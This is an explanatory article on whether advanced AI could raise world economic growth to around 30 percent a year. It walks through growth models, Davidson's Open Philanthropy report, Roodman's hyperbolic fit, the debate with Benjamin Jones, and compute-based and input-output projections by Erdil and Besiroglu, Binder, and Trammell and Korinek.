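# Could AI raise economic growth tenfold? Growth models, compute-based projections and expert forecasts

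## What would tenfold growth mean, and how do economists explain growth?

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of the goods and services that people produce, adjusted for inflation. Economists call that value gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product (GWP) for the world. GWP has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. Since at least 2001, when Robin Hanson published a growth model with machine workers, economists have modelled whether artificial intelligence could raise that rate many times over. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave the question its present form. Davidson defined explosive growth as GWP growth above 30 percent a year, about ten times the rate since 1900, and asked whether it could happen by 2100. Most economists and forecasters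 who have answered surveys expect growth far below that rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a stricter definition, which requires GWP in a given year to exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it recovered to 95 a year later, that 36 percent growth would not count. They also mean output as statistical agencies measure it, and GDP has known gaps. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, mention free digital goods and quality gains in personalised services. AI could make people better off in such ways without adding much to measured growth.

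### Three percent and thirty percent

An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3 percent and about 2.6 years at 30 percent. Because growth compounds, ten times the rate brings far more than ten times the gain. A decade at 3 percent raises output by about a third, while a decade at 30 percent multiplies it by almost 14.

| Growth per year | Where it has occurred | Doubling time | Output after ten years, from 100 |
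|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US income per person since 1870 | 35 years | 122 |
| 3% | World output since 1900 | 23 years | 134 |
| 9.5% | China, 1979 to 2018 | 7.6 years | 248 |
| 30% | No sustained case for the world | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a plain-language companion piece by Davidson (2021), uses familiar changes to illustrate tenfold growth. Factories and households in Britain and the United States switched to electricity between about 1880 and 1950. At ten times the pace, the switch would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost about $10,000 and allowed half an hour of talk. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken four years at the faster pace. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, could continue at their present pace if others moved fast enough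 to make up for it.

Rich countries have never sustained growth this fast for long. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts growth in US GDP per person at around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, which compounds to roughly a twentyfold rise. Jones repeats the 2 percent figure in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). World output has grown slightly faster because the population has also grown and poorer countries have been catching up.

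China is the prime example of catch-up growth. Its real GDP grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Economic Rise* (2019), and the World Bank has called this the fastest sustained expansion by a major economy in history. Forty years at that rate multiply an economy by about 38. At 30 percent a year, an economy would grow that much in less than 14 years. China could adopt technology already developed elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do. Even so, its growth slowed as its economy matured, from 14.2 percent in 2007 to 6.6 percent in 2018.

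### Machines, workers and technology

Economists explain growth with a production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs behind it. A standard one is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output. K is capital, the stock of machines, buildings, computers and other equipment. L is labour, the number of workers or the hours they work. The exponent α is capital's weight, about one third in today's economy. A is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. Nobody observes A directly. RAND, a US research organisation, describes TFP as a residual, the part of labour productivity growth that remains after allowing for better-qualified workers and more capital per worker. Growth theorists interpret A as the level of technology or the stock of ideas, though a residual also includes anything else the other terms miss.

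Capital and labour together have constant returns, so doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Capital alone has diminishing returns. With α at one third, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only 26 percent. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would gain most would raise output. Once ten billion were in use, another billion would add very little, because each laptop needs a person to work on it.

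Saving alone therefore cannot produce permanent growth. Suppose A and L both equal 1, people invest 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year. Capital builds up until it reaches 8 units. Output is then 2 and investment is 0.4, which is just enough to replace the capital that wears out each year, so growth stops. More workers would restart growth without making the average worker richer. Better technology would raise income per worker, both directly and because higher output pays for more machines. In the long run, output per worker grows at the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α, or one and a half times as fast as A when α is one third.

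How much a shortage of workers matters depends on how easily machines can replace them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. It is zero for left and right shoes, infinite for two brands of the same petrol, and exactly 1 in the production function above. When σ is below 1, the scarcest input limits total output. If one worker and one machine produce 1 unit between them, with equal weights and σ = 0.5, adding machines can never raise output above 2. When σ is 1, output has no such ceiling, but each machine adds less than the one before. When σ is above 1, output eventually rises almost in proportion to the number of machines, even without more workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, put the current σ between capital and labour at no more than 1.

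### Ideas and increasing returns

Technology grows because people have new ideas. Unlike machines and workers, ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones points out that giving a million workers computers takes a million computers, but someone needs to write a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the amount of capital per person, but on the total stock of ideas.

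Increasing returns follow from this, as the economist Paul Romer argued in 1990. A firm can double a factory's output by building an identical one next to it, with the same machines and the same number of workers. It can reuse the blueprint without inventing it again. Since doubling the physical inputs is enough to double output, doubling the ideas as well must more than double it. In the equation above, doubling K and L doubles output, and doubling A as well quadruples it.

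Researchers produce the ideas, and the model needs a second equation for how they do it:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount of new technology per year. R is research input, roughly the number of researchers with an allowance for skill, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make fewer than twice as many discoveries, since some of them are after the same thing. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

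g = δ R^λ / A^β

If β were zero, a constant number of researchers would keep technology growing at a constant rate for ever. When β is above zero, the denominator rises as technology advances, and growth slows unless research input rises too. Economists call this version the semi-endogenous growth model. For g to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If research input grows at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at βg, so

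g = (λ/β) n = r n

The ratio r is the returns to research, the percentage gain in technology from 1 percent more cumulative research input. If growth departs from rn, it gradually returns. When technology grows faster than rn, for example, the denominator outgrows the numerator and g falls. Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. A one-off doubling of R raises growth only temporarily before it returns to rn, but with r at 0.32, it leaves technology about 25 percent higher than it would have been.

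### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The main evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with productivity growth for the US economy as a whole and for particular industries, products and firms. If β were zero, the two should rise together. Instead, research effort rose steeply nearly everywhere while productivity growth stayed flat or fell. In the best-known case, computer chips, density doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

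Erdil and Besiroglu take from this work an estimate of r = 0.32 for US productivity as a whole. At that value, keeping growth steady requires almost nine times the research input each time technology doubles. If research input grows by 4 percent a year, close to the long-run American rate, technology grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 percent a year. Multiplying by 1.5 to account for the extra capital gives growth in output per worker of about 1.9 percent a year, very close to the historical 2 percent.

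That rate may not last. Research input has grown much faster than population because a rising share of people went into research, and that share cannot rise forever. Jones attributes only around 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth and the rest to more schooling, a better allocation of talent and greater research intensity. Longer schooling cannot permanently substitute for more researchers either, because it raises each person's productivity once and then stops adding to growth. If research input grew by 1 percent a year, the same arithmetic would give technology growth of about 0.3 percent. For research alone to raise output per worker by 30 percent a year, research input would have to grow by roughly 70 percent a year, which no human population can supply.

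Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a blog commentary on the Bloom estimates, questions why a constant percentage gain should be the benchmark, since a richer economy might reasonably expect each innovation to matter less in proportion. The objection has some force for chips, where Jones puts β at about 0.2. Any value below 1 means that absolute gains have become easier even as percentage gains have become harder. For the whole economy, Jones estimates β at about 3 (with λ at 1), so absolute gains have become harder too. These estimates imply an r of about 5 for chips and about a third for the economy.

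*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* raises a different objection. Research productivity could be falling because of the way people organise science, rather than because ideas are getting harder to find. Data on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish between these explanations. If institutions are the cause, r describes twentieth-century research and could change with reform or a different kind of researcher.

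### What counts as transformative AI

The term transformative AI has several meanings in writing on AI and growth. Loosely, it is AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, defined it as AI that drives GWP to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set a lower threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as TFP growth at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. Using the 1.3 percent above, that is about 4 to 6.5 percent for TFP and 6 to 10 percent for output per worker. AI could meet this threshold without making growth faster than China's.

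Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI by its mechanism, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. At a 2025 conference on the subject, Agrawal and colleagues asked participants to start from a capability instead. They borrowed "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: millions of systems as good as the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times as fast. The choice of definition affects how to read a forecast. Cotra's definition includes 20 percent growth, so the only uncertainty is whether such AI arrives, whereas AI that meets a capability definition might hardly change growth.

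### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant rate is exponential. At 10 percent a year, an output of 100 becomes 110, 121, 133 and 146. Growth is super-exponential when the rate rises. If the rate goes from 10 to 20 to 30 to 40 percent, the same 100 becomes 110, 132, 172 and 240.

Hyperbolic growth is an extreme form of this, in which the growth rate rises so fast that output in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, an economy might start at 100 and double to 200 after 50 years, to 400 after another 25, and to 800 after another 12.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into the first 100 years. Growth starts at 1 percent a year, reaches 4 percent after 75 years, and passes 30 percent about three years before year 100. No real economy could follow the curve all the way, and some limit that the equation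 omits would have to slow growth first.

Erdil and Besiroglu write the general case as dY/dt ∝ Y^c, where Y is output. Growth is exponential if c equals 1 and hyperbolic if c is above 1. In their model, c is the returns to scale of the inputs that people can increase by reinvesting output. Today people can increase ideas and machines this way, but not the number of workers, so c stays below 1.

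## What is Davidson's argument that AI could bring 30 percent growth?

For most of history, higher output brought more workers, because people with more food raised more children. Davidson argues that this feedback made growth speed up over thousands of years, and that it ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do human work would restore the feedback, because higher output would pay for more machines to do that work. Growth could then climb to 30 percent a year.

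### Two trends

Davidson begins with two growth records that support different forecasts. In the first, GDP per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Most long-range forecasts extend that trend to 2100, and the growth experts in a survey he cites expected much the same.

Annual growth in gross world product is estimated to have first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500, so another might take only decades. If the interval had shrunk by the same factor again, about thirteen, the next rise would have taken less than 40 years and growth would have reached 30 percent before 1950. The dates are too rough to predict when growth might reach that rate.

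One of Davidson's colleagues had already turned the longer record into a proper forecast. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted world output since 10,000 BCE to an equation in which growth depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate of Y = s Y^B

Here s is a constant and B, which is c − 1 in the earlier notation, measures how strongly size raises growth. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. The full version allows for depreciation and for random shocks such as epidemics. Most of the historical figures lie close to the middle of the range that the fitted model predicts for them. Because the shocks are random, the model gives a range of dates at which output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. Davidson used the same model to estimate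 the first year of explosive growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

Such curves have misled people before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

Davidson does not rely on Roodman's extrapolation alone either. Without the shocks and depreciation, the equation puts growth at roughly 1.8 divided by the number of years left before output becomes infinite. For 2019, 28 years before the median date, this gives growth of 6.5 percent, about twice the actual rate. Davidson therefore built a variant that starts from recent growth. Each time GWP grows by a factor of 1.6, the variant multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from past changes, with more weight on recent ones.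 This gives a median date of 2093 for explosive growth, with a 10 percent chance that it happens by 2036 and a 15 percent chance that it never happens.

His deeper objection is that the cause of the trend disappeared in rich countries long ago. Roodman's equation contains only output, but it simplifies a larger model in which higher output leads to population growth.

### Why growth stopped speeding up

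An input is accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are always accumulable, and workers once were too, because extra output fed more people, some of whom had new ideas that raised output again. According to an Open Philanthropy essay on Roodman's work, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep mostly led to larger populations, with little gain in living standards.

From about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Higher output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. Davidson thinks this is why growth levelled off in the twentieth century.

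A simplified version of the model behind Roodman's equation shows how much the change could matter. If people spend a fixed share of output on research, growth speeds up when

S + r > 1

S is the combined weight in production of the inputs that can accumulate, excluding technology, and r is the returns to research. Roodman uses illustrative weights of 0.3 each for machines, population and skills, which leaves 0.1 for natural resources. Reworking the Bloom estimates to measure research by spending gives a β of 4, and so an r of 0.25. When machines, population and skills could all accumulate, S + r was 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, and growth accelerated. Without population, S + r is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, which is too low for growth to accelerate.

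On these weights, the demographic transition was enough to stop growth from accelerating, but the measured difficulty of finding new ideas was not enough on its own. While population still responded to output, r could have fallen as low as 0.1 before growth stopped accelerating. Once population stopped responding, r would have had to exceed 0.4 for growth to keep accelerating. Davidson reaches the same conclusion from several models, though he allows that the cause remains uncertain.

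If a company could build AI robots that did any human job at lower cost, output could again be used to increase the supply of labour. It could buy more robots, which would do research as well as production. This loop could run faster than the original because the number of robots would depend on how many the economy could build, not on how many children parents could raise. Davidson adds that standard models of twentieth-century growth also tend to produce explosive growth once machines can replace workers, so the argument does not depend on ancient history alone.

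Davidson's argument roughly requires AI to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and putting new technology to use, though it need not match people at everything. He uses a "virtual worker" as a stand-in, meaning AI that can do anything a highly skilled person could do remotely. He expects such AI would soon design the robots needed for physical work.

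### Steady growth on a knife edge

Davidson argues that the long record of 2 percent growth gives only limited reason to expect it to continue, because economists have found it surprisingly hard to explain why growth should be steady at all.

In the earlier research equation, if the number of researchers is fixed and technology initially grows at 2 percent a year, that rate lasts when β is exactly zero, as in Romer's 1990 model. If β is 0.1, growth falls to about 0.7 percent after 1,000 years and keeps falling. If β is −0.1, technology becomes infinite after 500 years. Economists call the requirement that β be exactly zero a knife-edge condition, because even the smallest departure changes the long-run result completely.

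There is no obvious reason for β to stay at zero. Research slows as easy discoveries run out and speeds up as tools and knowledge improve, and β is zero only if these effects cancel exactly. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, said of a similar model that only someone who believes in the tooth fairy would expect such luck. Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models produces steady growth only under some knife-edge condition.

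The semi-endogenous model makes the least troubling assumption, which is that the number of researchers grows at a steady rate. This is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, and Davidson puts about 75 percent on this explanation of recent growth. The model also implies a slowdown, because the United Nations expects population growth to fall this century. Davidson cites a 2017 projection by Kruse-Andersen in which income per person grows by an average of only 0.45 percent a year to 2100. He therefore thinks growth will most likely slow if powerful AI does not arrive. In his shorter summary, he gives at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only every 50 years or so, or grow about 1.4 percent a year.

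US history only partly fits this explanation. As Roodman points out, US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person held up. Other sources of growth, such as more schooling, may have offset the slower population growth.

Some economists have also proposed forces that could keep growth steady. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, faster progress attracts new firms, which spread research more thinly and hold growth down. Davidson doubts this model, partly because it implies that banning new firms would make output grow to infinity. He still sees about a 25 percent chance that output per person keeps growing around 2 percent a year until 2100. The knife-edge argument weakens the case for expecting steady growth, but it supports stagnation as much as a boom.

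### Davidson's probabilities

In his main text, Davidson multiplies two cautious figures to get a more than 10 percent chance of explosive growth from AI this century. He puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then bring explosive growth at more than one in three.

An appendix gives his best guesses, which are higher. He puts the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 at about 45 percent, choosing that date to leave two decades for growth to build up. Given such AI, he sees an 80 percent chance of a strong tendency towards explosive growth and a 75 percent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it, which together make 60 percent. Multiplying 45 percent by 60 percent gives 27 percent. He adds a small chance of explosive growth from some other cause and rounds the total to 30 percent.

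| Growth in world output per person before 2100 | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than 10 years | About 30% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | About 8% |
| Average of 1.5% to 5% | About 25% |
| Average below 1.5% | About 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding. Davidson says that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth as low as 15 percent or as high as 60 percent. He told a reader of his summary that the estimates assume civilisation does not collapse.

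The 45 percent is a forecast of AI progress from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and later evidence about AI can change it a great deal. The 60 percent is less affected by such evidence because it is mainly a judgement about economics. Its weakest part is the allowance for bottlenecks, which Davidson says he had researched very little.

Davidson has since described a more direct route to rapid progress. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* reports that he expects human-level AI to put billions of virtual researchers to work on improving AI itself. Better AI would then improve AI research directly, whereas in the 2021 argument the economy has to grow before it can pay for more AI workers.

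### How good is the historical evidence?

Estimates of world output before about 1500 are highly uncertain, but when Roodman moved them to the top and bottom of their uncertainty ranges, his median date for explosive growth shifted by less than five years. Any series that starts with very slow growth and ends near 3 percent will produce an accelerating curve. The starting date matters more. Davidson refitted the model to shorter series and found that the chance of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above one half with data from 1300 onwards, but not with data from 1600 onwards.

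Growth was almost certainly once much slower. Benjamin Jones repeats an argument for this in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report. US income per person is now about 100 times what a person needs to stay alive. At 2 percent a year, income grows a hundredfold in only about 230 years. If growth had always been that fast, Americans in the late eighteenth century would have been on the edge of starvation, and their ancestors could not have survived.

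It is less clear whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped. Ben Garfinkel, who has studied the same data, favours the view that the growth rate rose in a single slow step between about 1500 and 1900. Davidson concedes that the rate may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, which would undermine the evidence for a long feedback loop. Growth around the industrial revolution was also faster than Roodman's model predicts, which fits a step better than a smooth curve.

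Davidson answers that past steps in growth would not rule out explosive growth, since anyone who accepts them must explain why there will be no more. In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson treated history as a series of exponential phases and tentatively predicted a new one by 2100, in which the world economy would double every two weeks or faster. But a handful of past steps is a poor guide to the next. If the industrial revolution had causes other than population and ideas, making labour accumulable again might not repeat it.

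Michael Kremer's 1993 study offers some evidence for the feedback loop. Kremer compared five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another by about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Regions that started with more people should have produced more ideas. By 1500, the regions ranked in exactly the same order by technology as by initial population. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but it could have another cause. For example, Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, and that alone might explain its earlier farming.

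Archaeological population data fit Kremer's theory less well. A reader commenting on Davidson's summary described a master's thesis that tested the theory with radiocarbon dates. The thesis found a few jumps and long periods of stagnation, including thousands of years in China after farming began, but no steady link between population and growth. The reader warned that the work was rushed. Even so, the evidence that more people produce more ideas is stronger than the evidence for 10,000 years of smooth acceleration.

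### Diminishing returns and infinite output

The condition S + r > 1 already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, so that alone does not defeat the argument. If AI workers multiply fast enough, research input can grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. The objection is stronger if AI automates research but people still have to produce the goods. In one model of that case, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, growth slows whenever β is above 1, as it appears to be for the economy as a whole. Davidson replies that fully automated research would probably lead to automated production too. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on AI transforming production as well as science.

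Another objection is that a model must be wrong if its output becomes infinite within a finite time, and Solow joked about such models. Davidson answers that theories often work within a limited range, as Newton's mechanics does at speeds far below that of light. Physical limits would eventually end the acceleration, and some models produce rising growth without infinite output. Roodman takes the infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. Output could rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse if growth destroyed the natural resources it needs. These arguments leave open whether limits would take hold before growth reached 30 percent or long after.

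### The exchange with Benjamin Jones

Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, one of several economists who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, praised its clarity and balance but thought 30 percent growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that anyone who ruled out a tenfold rise in growth would have been wrong in 5000 BCE and again in 1750. Jones objected that the ratio depends on the starting point. If ancient growth was 0.3 percent, the rate rose tenfold, but if it was 0.03 percent, it rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History shows a rise of about 3 percentage points, far short of 30.

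Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and relied on it less afterwards. But he argued that an economist using Jones's method in 1600, when growth had risen by about 0.3 percentage points, would have ruled out 3 percent growth because it was unprecedented, and would have been wrong. The example is a good answer to anyone who rejects 30 percent growth without considering it, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

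Jones also estimated that 25 years of 30 percent growth would make people 1,000 times richer. He was rounding, and exact compounding gives about 700 times, still far more than the hundredfold gain from bare survival to present American incomes. He added that new technology on that scale would require new infrastructure and equipment, and that owners of old equipment and workers with old skills would resist it. Davidson replied that much early progress had gone into feeding more people, so income understates it. He compared ten years of 30 percent growth to the past century of progress, which he called extreme, but less so than Jones's comparison.

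Davidson then suggested a route that would need fewer inventions. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth. Jones thought this shifted the argument from new technology to catch-up growth. Poor countries already fail to use much existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he thought Davidson had not shown how AI would solve those problems. Davidson replied that highly skilled migrants to poor countries usually earn high salaries there, which suggests that a shortage of skilled labour is part of what holds these countries back, and that AI could supply this labour.

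Davidson and Jones disagreed most about tasks that AI cannot speed up. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent, whereas Davidson's assumptions gave a fourfold increase. Davidson accepted that political resistance could cause long delays but doubted that it could stop growth permanently, because a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the rest.

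By the end, Jones and Davidson had moved closer on how long a boom might last. Jones noted that a century of 30 percent growth would multiply income 250 billion times, which he considered practically infinite. He thought a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible. Davidson agreed that longer booms were less likely, and his best guess of 30 percent requires only a little more than ten years of such growth.

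In his review, *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek found the report inspiring but its answers necessarily speculative. He also questioned what GWP should count, since an economy of AI systems might grow by 30 percent a year while the human economy it trades with grows more slowly. Davidson addressed this distinction in his exchange with Jones, saying that output including what AIs and robots consume could plausibly grow at 30 percent for longer than human consumption could. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a later outside assessment from the Foundation for American Innovation, called Davidson's report and the Erdil and Besiroglu paper useful thought experiments with limited methods.

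## Why does growth speed up when machines can replace workers, and how fast could it get?

At present, investment alone cannot keep an economy growing, because machines need workers and each new machine adds less output than the one before. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, each new machine would add as much as the last, and investment alone could sustain growth. The pace would depend on how much machines produce in a year relative to what they cost.

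### Growth without a shortage of workers

In the production function Y = A K^α L^(1−α), capital has a weight of about one third and labour has the rest. If machines can do all the work, capital takes the whole weight. α becomes 1 and labour drops out:

Y = A K

A now measures how much output a unit of capital produces in a year. People invest a share s of output, and a share d of the capital stock wears out, so capital grows by sAK − dK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

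growth rate of K = sA − d

Suppose each dollar of capital produces 60 cents of output a year, people invest 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. An economy with $100 of capital produces $60, invests $15 and loses $5 to wear, so it ends the year with $110. A year later it has $121. Growth stays at 10 percent however large the economy becomes, whereas it would eventually stop if production depended on a fixed number of workers.

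Trammell and Korinek write the equation as Y = AK + BL, which allows for people to keep working. Because only the machines multiply, the human part, BL, shrinks to a negligible share of output and growth approaches the same rate.

When machines can replace workers, a one-off improvement in technology, A, also raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in the ordinary model it makes people richer but leaves long-run growth unchanged. For example, raising A from 0.60 to 0.66 lifts growth from 10 to 11.5 percent. If A keeps rising, so does the growth rate.

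The table follows the same economy in three cases. In each, output growth is the growth of capital plus the growth of technology, A. In the first case, technology doesn't change. In the second, human researchers raise A by 1.3 percent a year, about the recent American rate. In the third, A starts out growing at that rate, but machines do the research, so research input grows as fast as the capital stock. The third case uses Jones's β of about 3 for the US economy.

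| Year | A fixed | Human research | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| 20 | 10% | 16% | 24% |
| 30 | 10% | 18% | 53% |

Growth passes 30 percent after about 62 years with human research and after about 23 years with automated research. In the automated case, output in the equation becomes infinite around year 39.

Erdil and Besiroglu's review gives three arguments for explosive growth, and the first is that feedback between machines and ideas produces increasing returns. Growth rises if S + r > 1, where S is the combined weight of the inputs that can be accumulated. Full automation raises S to 1, so any positive r is enough. With r at 0.32, S only has to exceed 0.68, so the result would hold even if land and other fixed inputs had almost a third of the weight. But the condition doesn't show how fast growth would rise, and an economy that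 started with a low A could take a very long time to reach 30 percent growth.

### Why 30 percent and not 5?

The formula also shows how productive capital would have to be. With 5 percent depreciation and technology standing still, growth would be as follows:

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if people invest 25% | Growth if people invest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.29 (United States, 2019) | 2% | 9% |
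| $0.40 | 5% | 15% |
| $0.70 | 12.5% | 30% |
| $1.40 | 30% | 65% |

The first row uses Erdil and Besiroglu's figures of about $70 trillion for the US capital stock and $20 trillion for GDP. At that ratio, full automation would barely change the growth rate, and even an economy that invested all its output would grow by only 24 percent a year. Explosive growth therefore requires capital to become several times as productive as it is now, unless people invest far more.

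There is a good reason to expect a rise. Workers are scarce and expensive, so a cheap machine that replaced one would earn much more than an ordinary machine does today. Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument, a much larger effective workforce, puts numbers on this. They keep the standard production function, with a weight of 0.7 on labour, and assume no technological progress at all. The only change is that people can spend output on AI workers. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if

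cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They put the cost at about $15,000, based on a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and on 2023 prices for AI chips. At that cost, investing about 20 percent of output is enough. In the table's terms, a dollar of capital, split optimally between AI workers and other equipment, would produce about $1.50 a year.

The result depends heavily on that cost. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, which is also plausible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and a dollar of capital produces about 30 cents, much as it does now. The formula also ignores depreciation, although the chips in the estimate last only three years. With depreciation of around 30 percent a year, people would have to invest 40 percent of output. Robot bodies would add to the cost, and so would any rise in chip prices as demand grew. But the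 cost of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, so AI workers that arrived ten years later could be far cheaper.

A more serious weakness is how little equipment the AI workers would have. If each one costs $15,000, the best division of spending gives it about $6,400 of other capital, compared with about $390,000 for an American worker in 2019. A program that writes reports might need little more than its chips, but a robot that makes steel needs a steelworks. The production function assumes that extra workers can make up for missing equipment on a scale that nobody has observed.

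### How fast could factories copy themselves?

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, avoids this problem in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by starting from US input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Making steel takes ore, coal and electricity, for example, and building a power station takes steel, concrete and machinery. Binder keeps these 2017 production methods, assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, and calculates the mix of industries that can expand fastest together.

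Robots are a small part of the cost. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical version, assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock. At $30 an hour, its labour is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the thinking of about 130 workers, at about $3,300 per worker. These are guesses about future products. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and none can do everything a worker can.

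Even if a robot earns nine times its price in a year, the whole economy cannot grow that fast, because it also needs more mines, factories and power stations, which pay back much more slowly. After allowing for construction delays and higher mining costs, Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting everything would grow by about 80 percent a year, or by 160 percent if its factories never stopped. If people consumed part of the output, as a standard model of saving suggests, growth would be about 38 to 77 percent a year. Even if robots and computing were ten times as expensive, an economy that reinvested everything would double in just over two years, before allowing for those delays and mining costs.

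These rates are far above what today's ratio of output to capital would allow. Much of the existing capital is in homes, shops and offices, which do little to produce more capital. The fastest-growing economy would consist mainly of heavy industry, and its machines would run many more hours a week than today's.

Building such an economy would take time. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures the economy's size by its energy production. If people invest half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years, an average growth rate of about 17 percent a year, and doubles again in another 2.3 years, at about 35 percent a year. Investing half of output would be a large change, since the United States now invests about 18 percent of GDP. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to push investment up.

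Changing the production methods could make growth faster still. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers cheaper, shorter-lived buildings and methods that use more labour, and estimates that an economy reinvesting everything could double every four to eight months. One reader of the first part suspected that chip factories, which are complex and slow to build, would slow expansion. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, so extra spending could offset the delays. The tables show how much each industry buys but not how quickly an unusually complex one can expand, so they cannot settle this question.

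Binder's figures also measure physical output, and GDP could grow more slowly. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help, but people are still needed to produce consumer goods and services. If capital keeps its weight of one third in producing those goods and services, 30 percent annual growth in the capital stock raises consumption by only 10 percent a year.

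### Production matters more than research

Trammell and Korinek review models with many different assumptions. In nearly all of them, automating production greatly raises growth, even if people still do all the research, because the number of machines can then grow without more workers. Automating research alone may raise growth much less.

Suppose machines do all the research while people still make the goods. If technology improves by 1 percent, output rises by about 1 percent and pays for 1 percent more research machines. With r at one third, the extra research improves technology by another third of a percent, the next round adds a ninth, and later gains shrink toward zero. Together, these rounds make long-run growth one and a half times as fast. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

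Progress could still surge for a time. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as efficient as the brain. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. The surge might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate production. Research alone would cause explosive growth only if r exceeded 1, which may be true of AI software but not of the economy as a whole.

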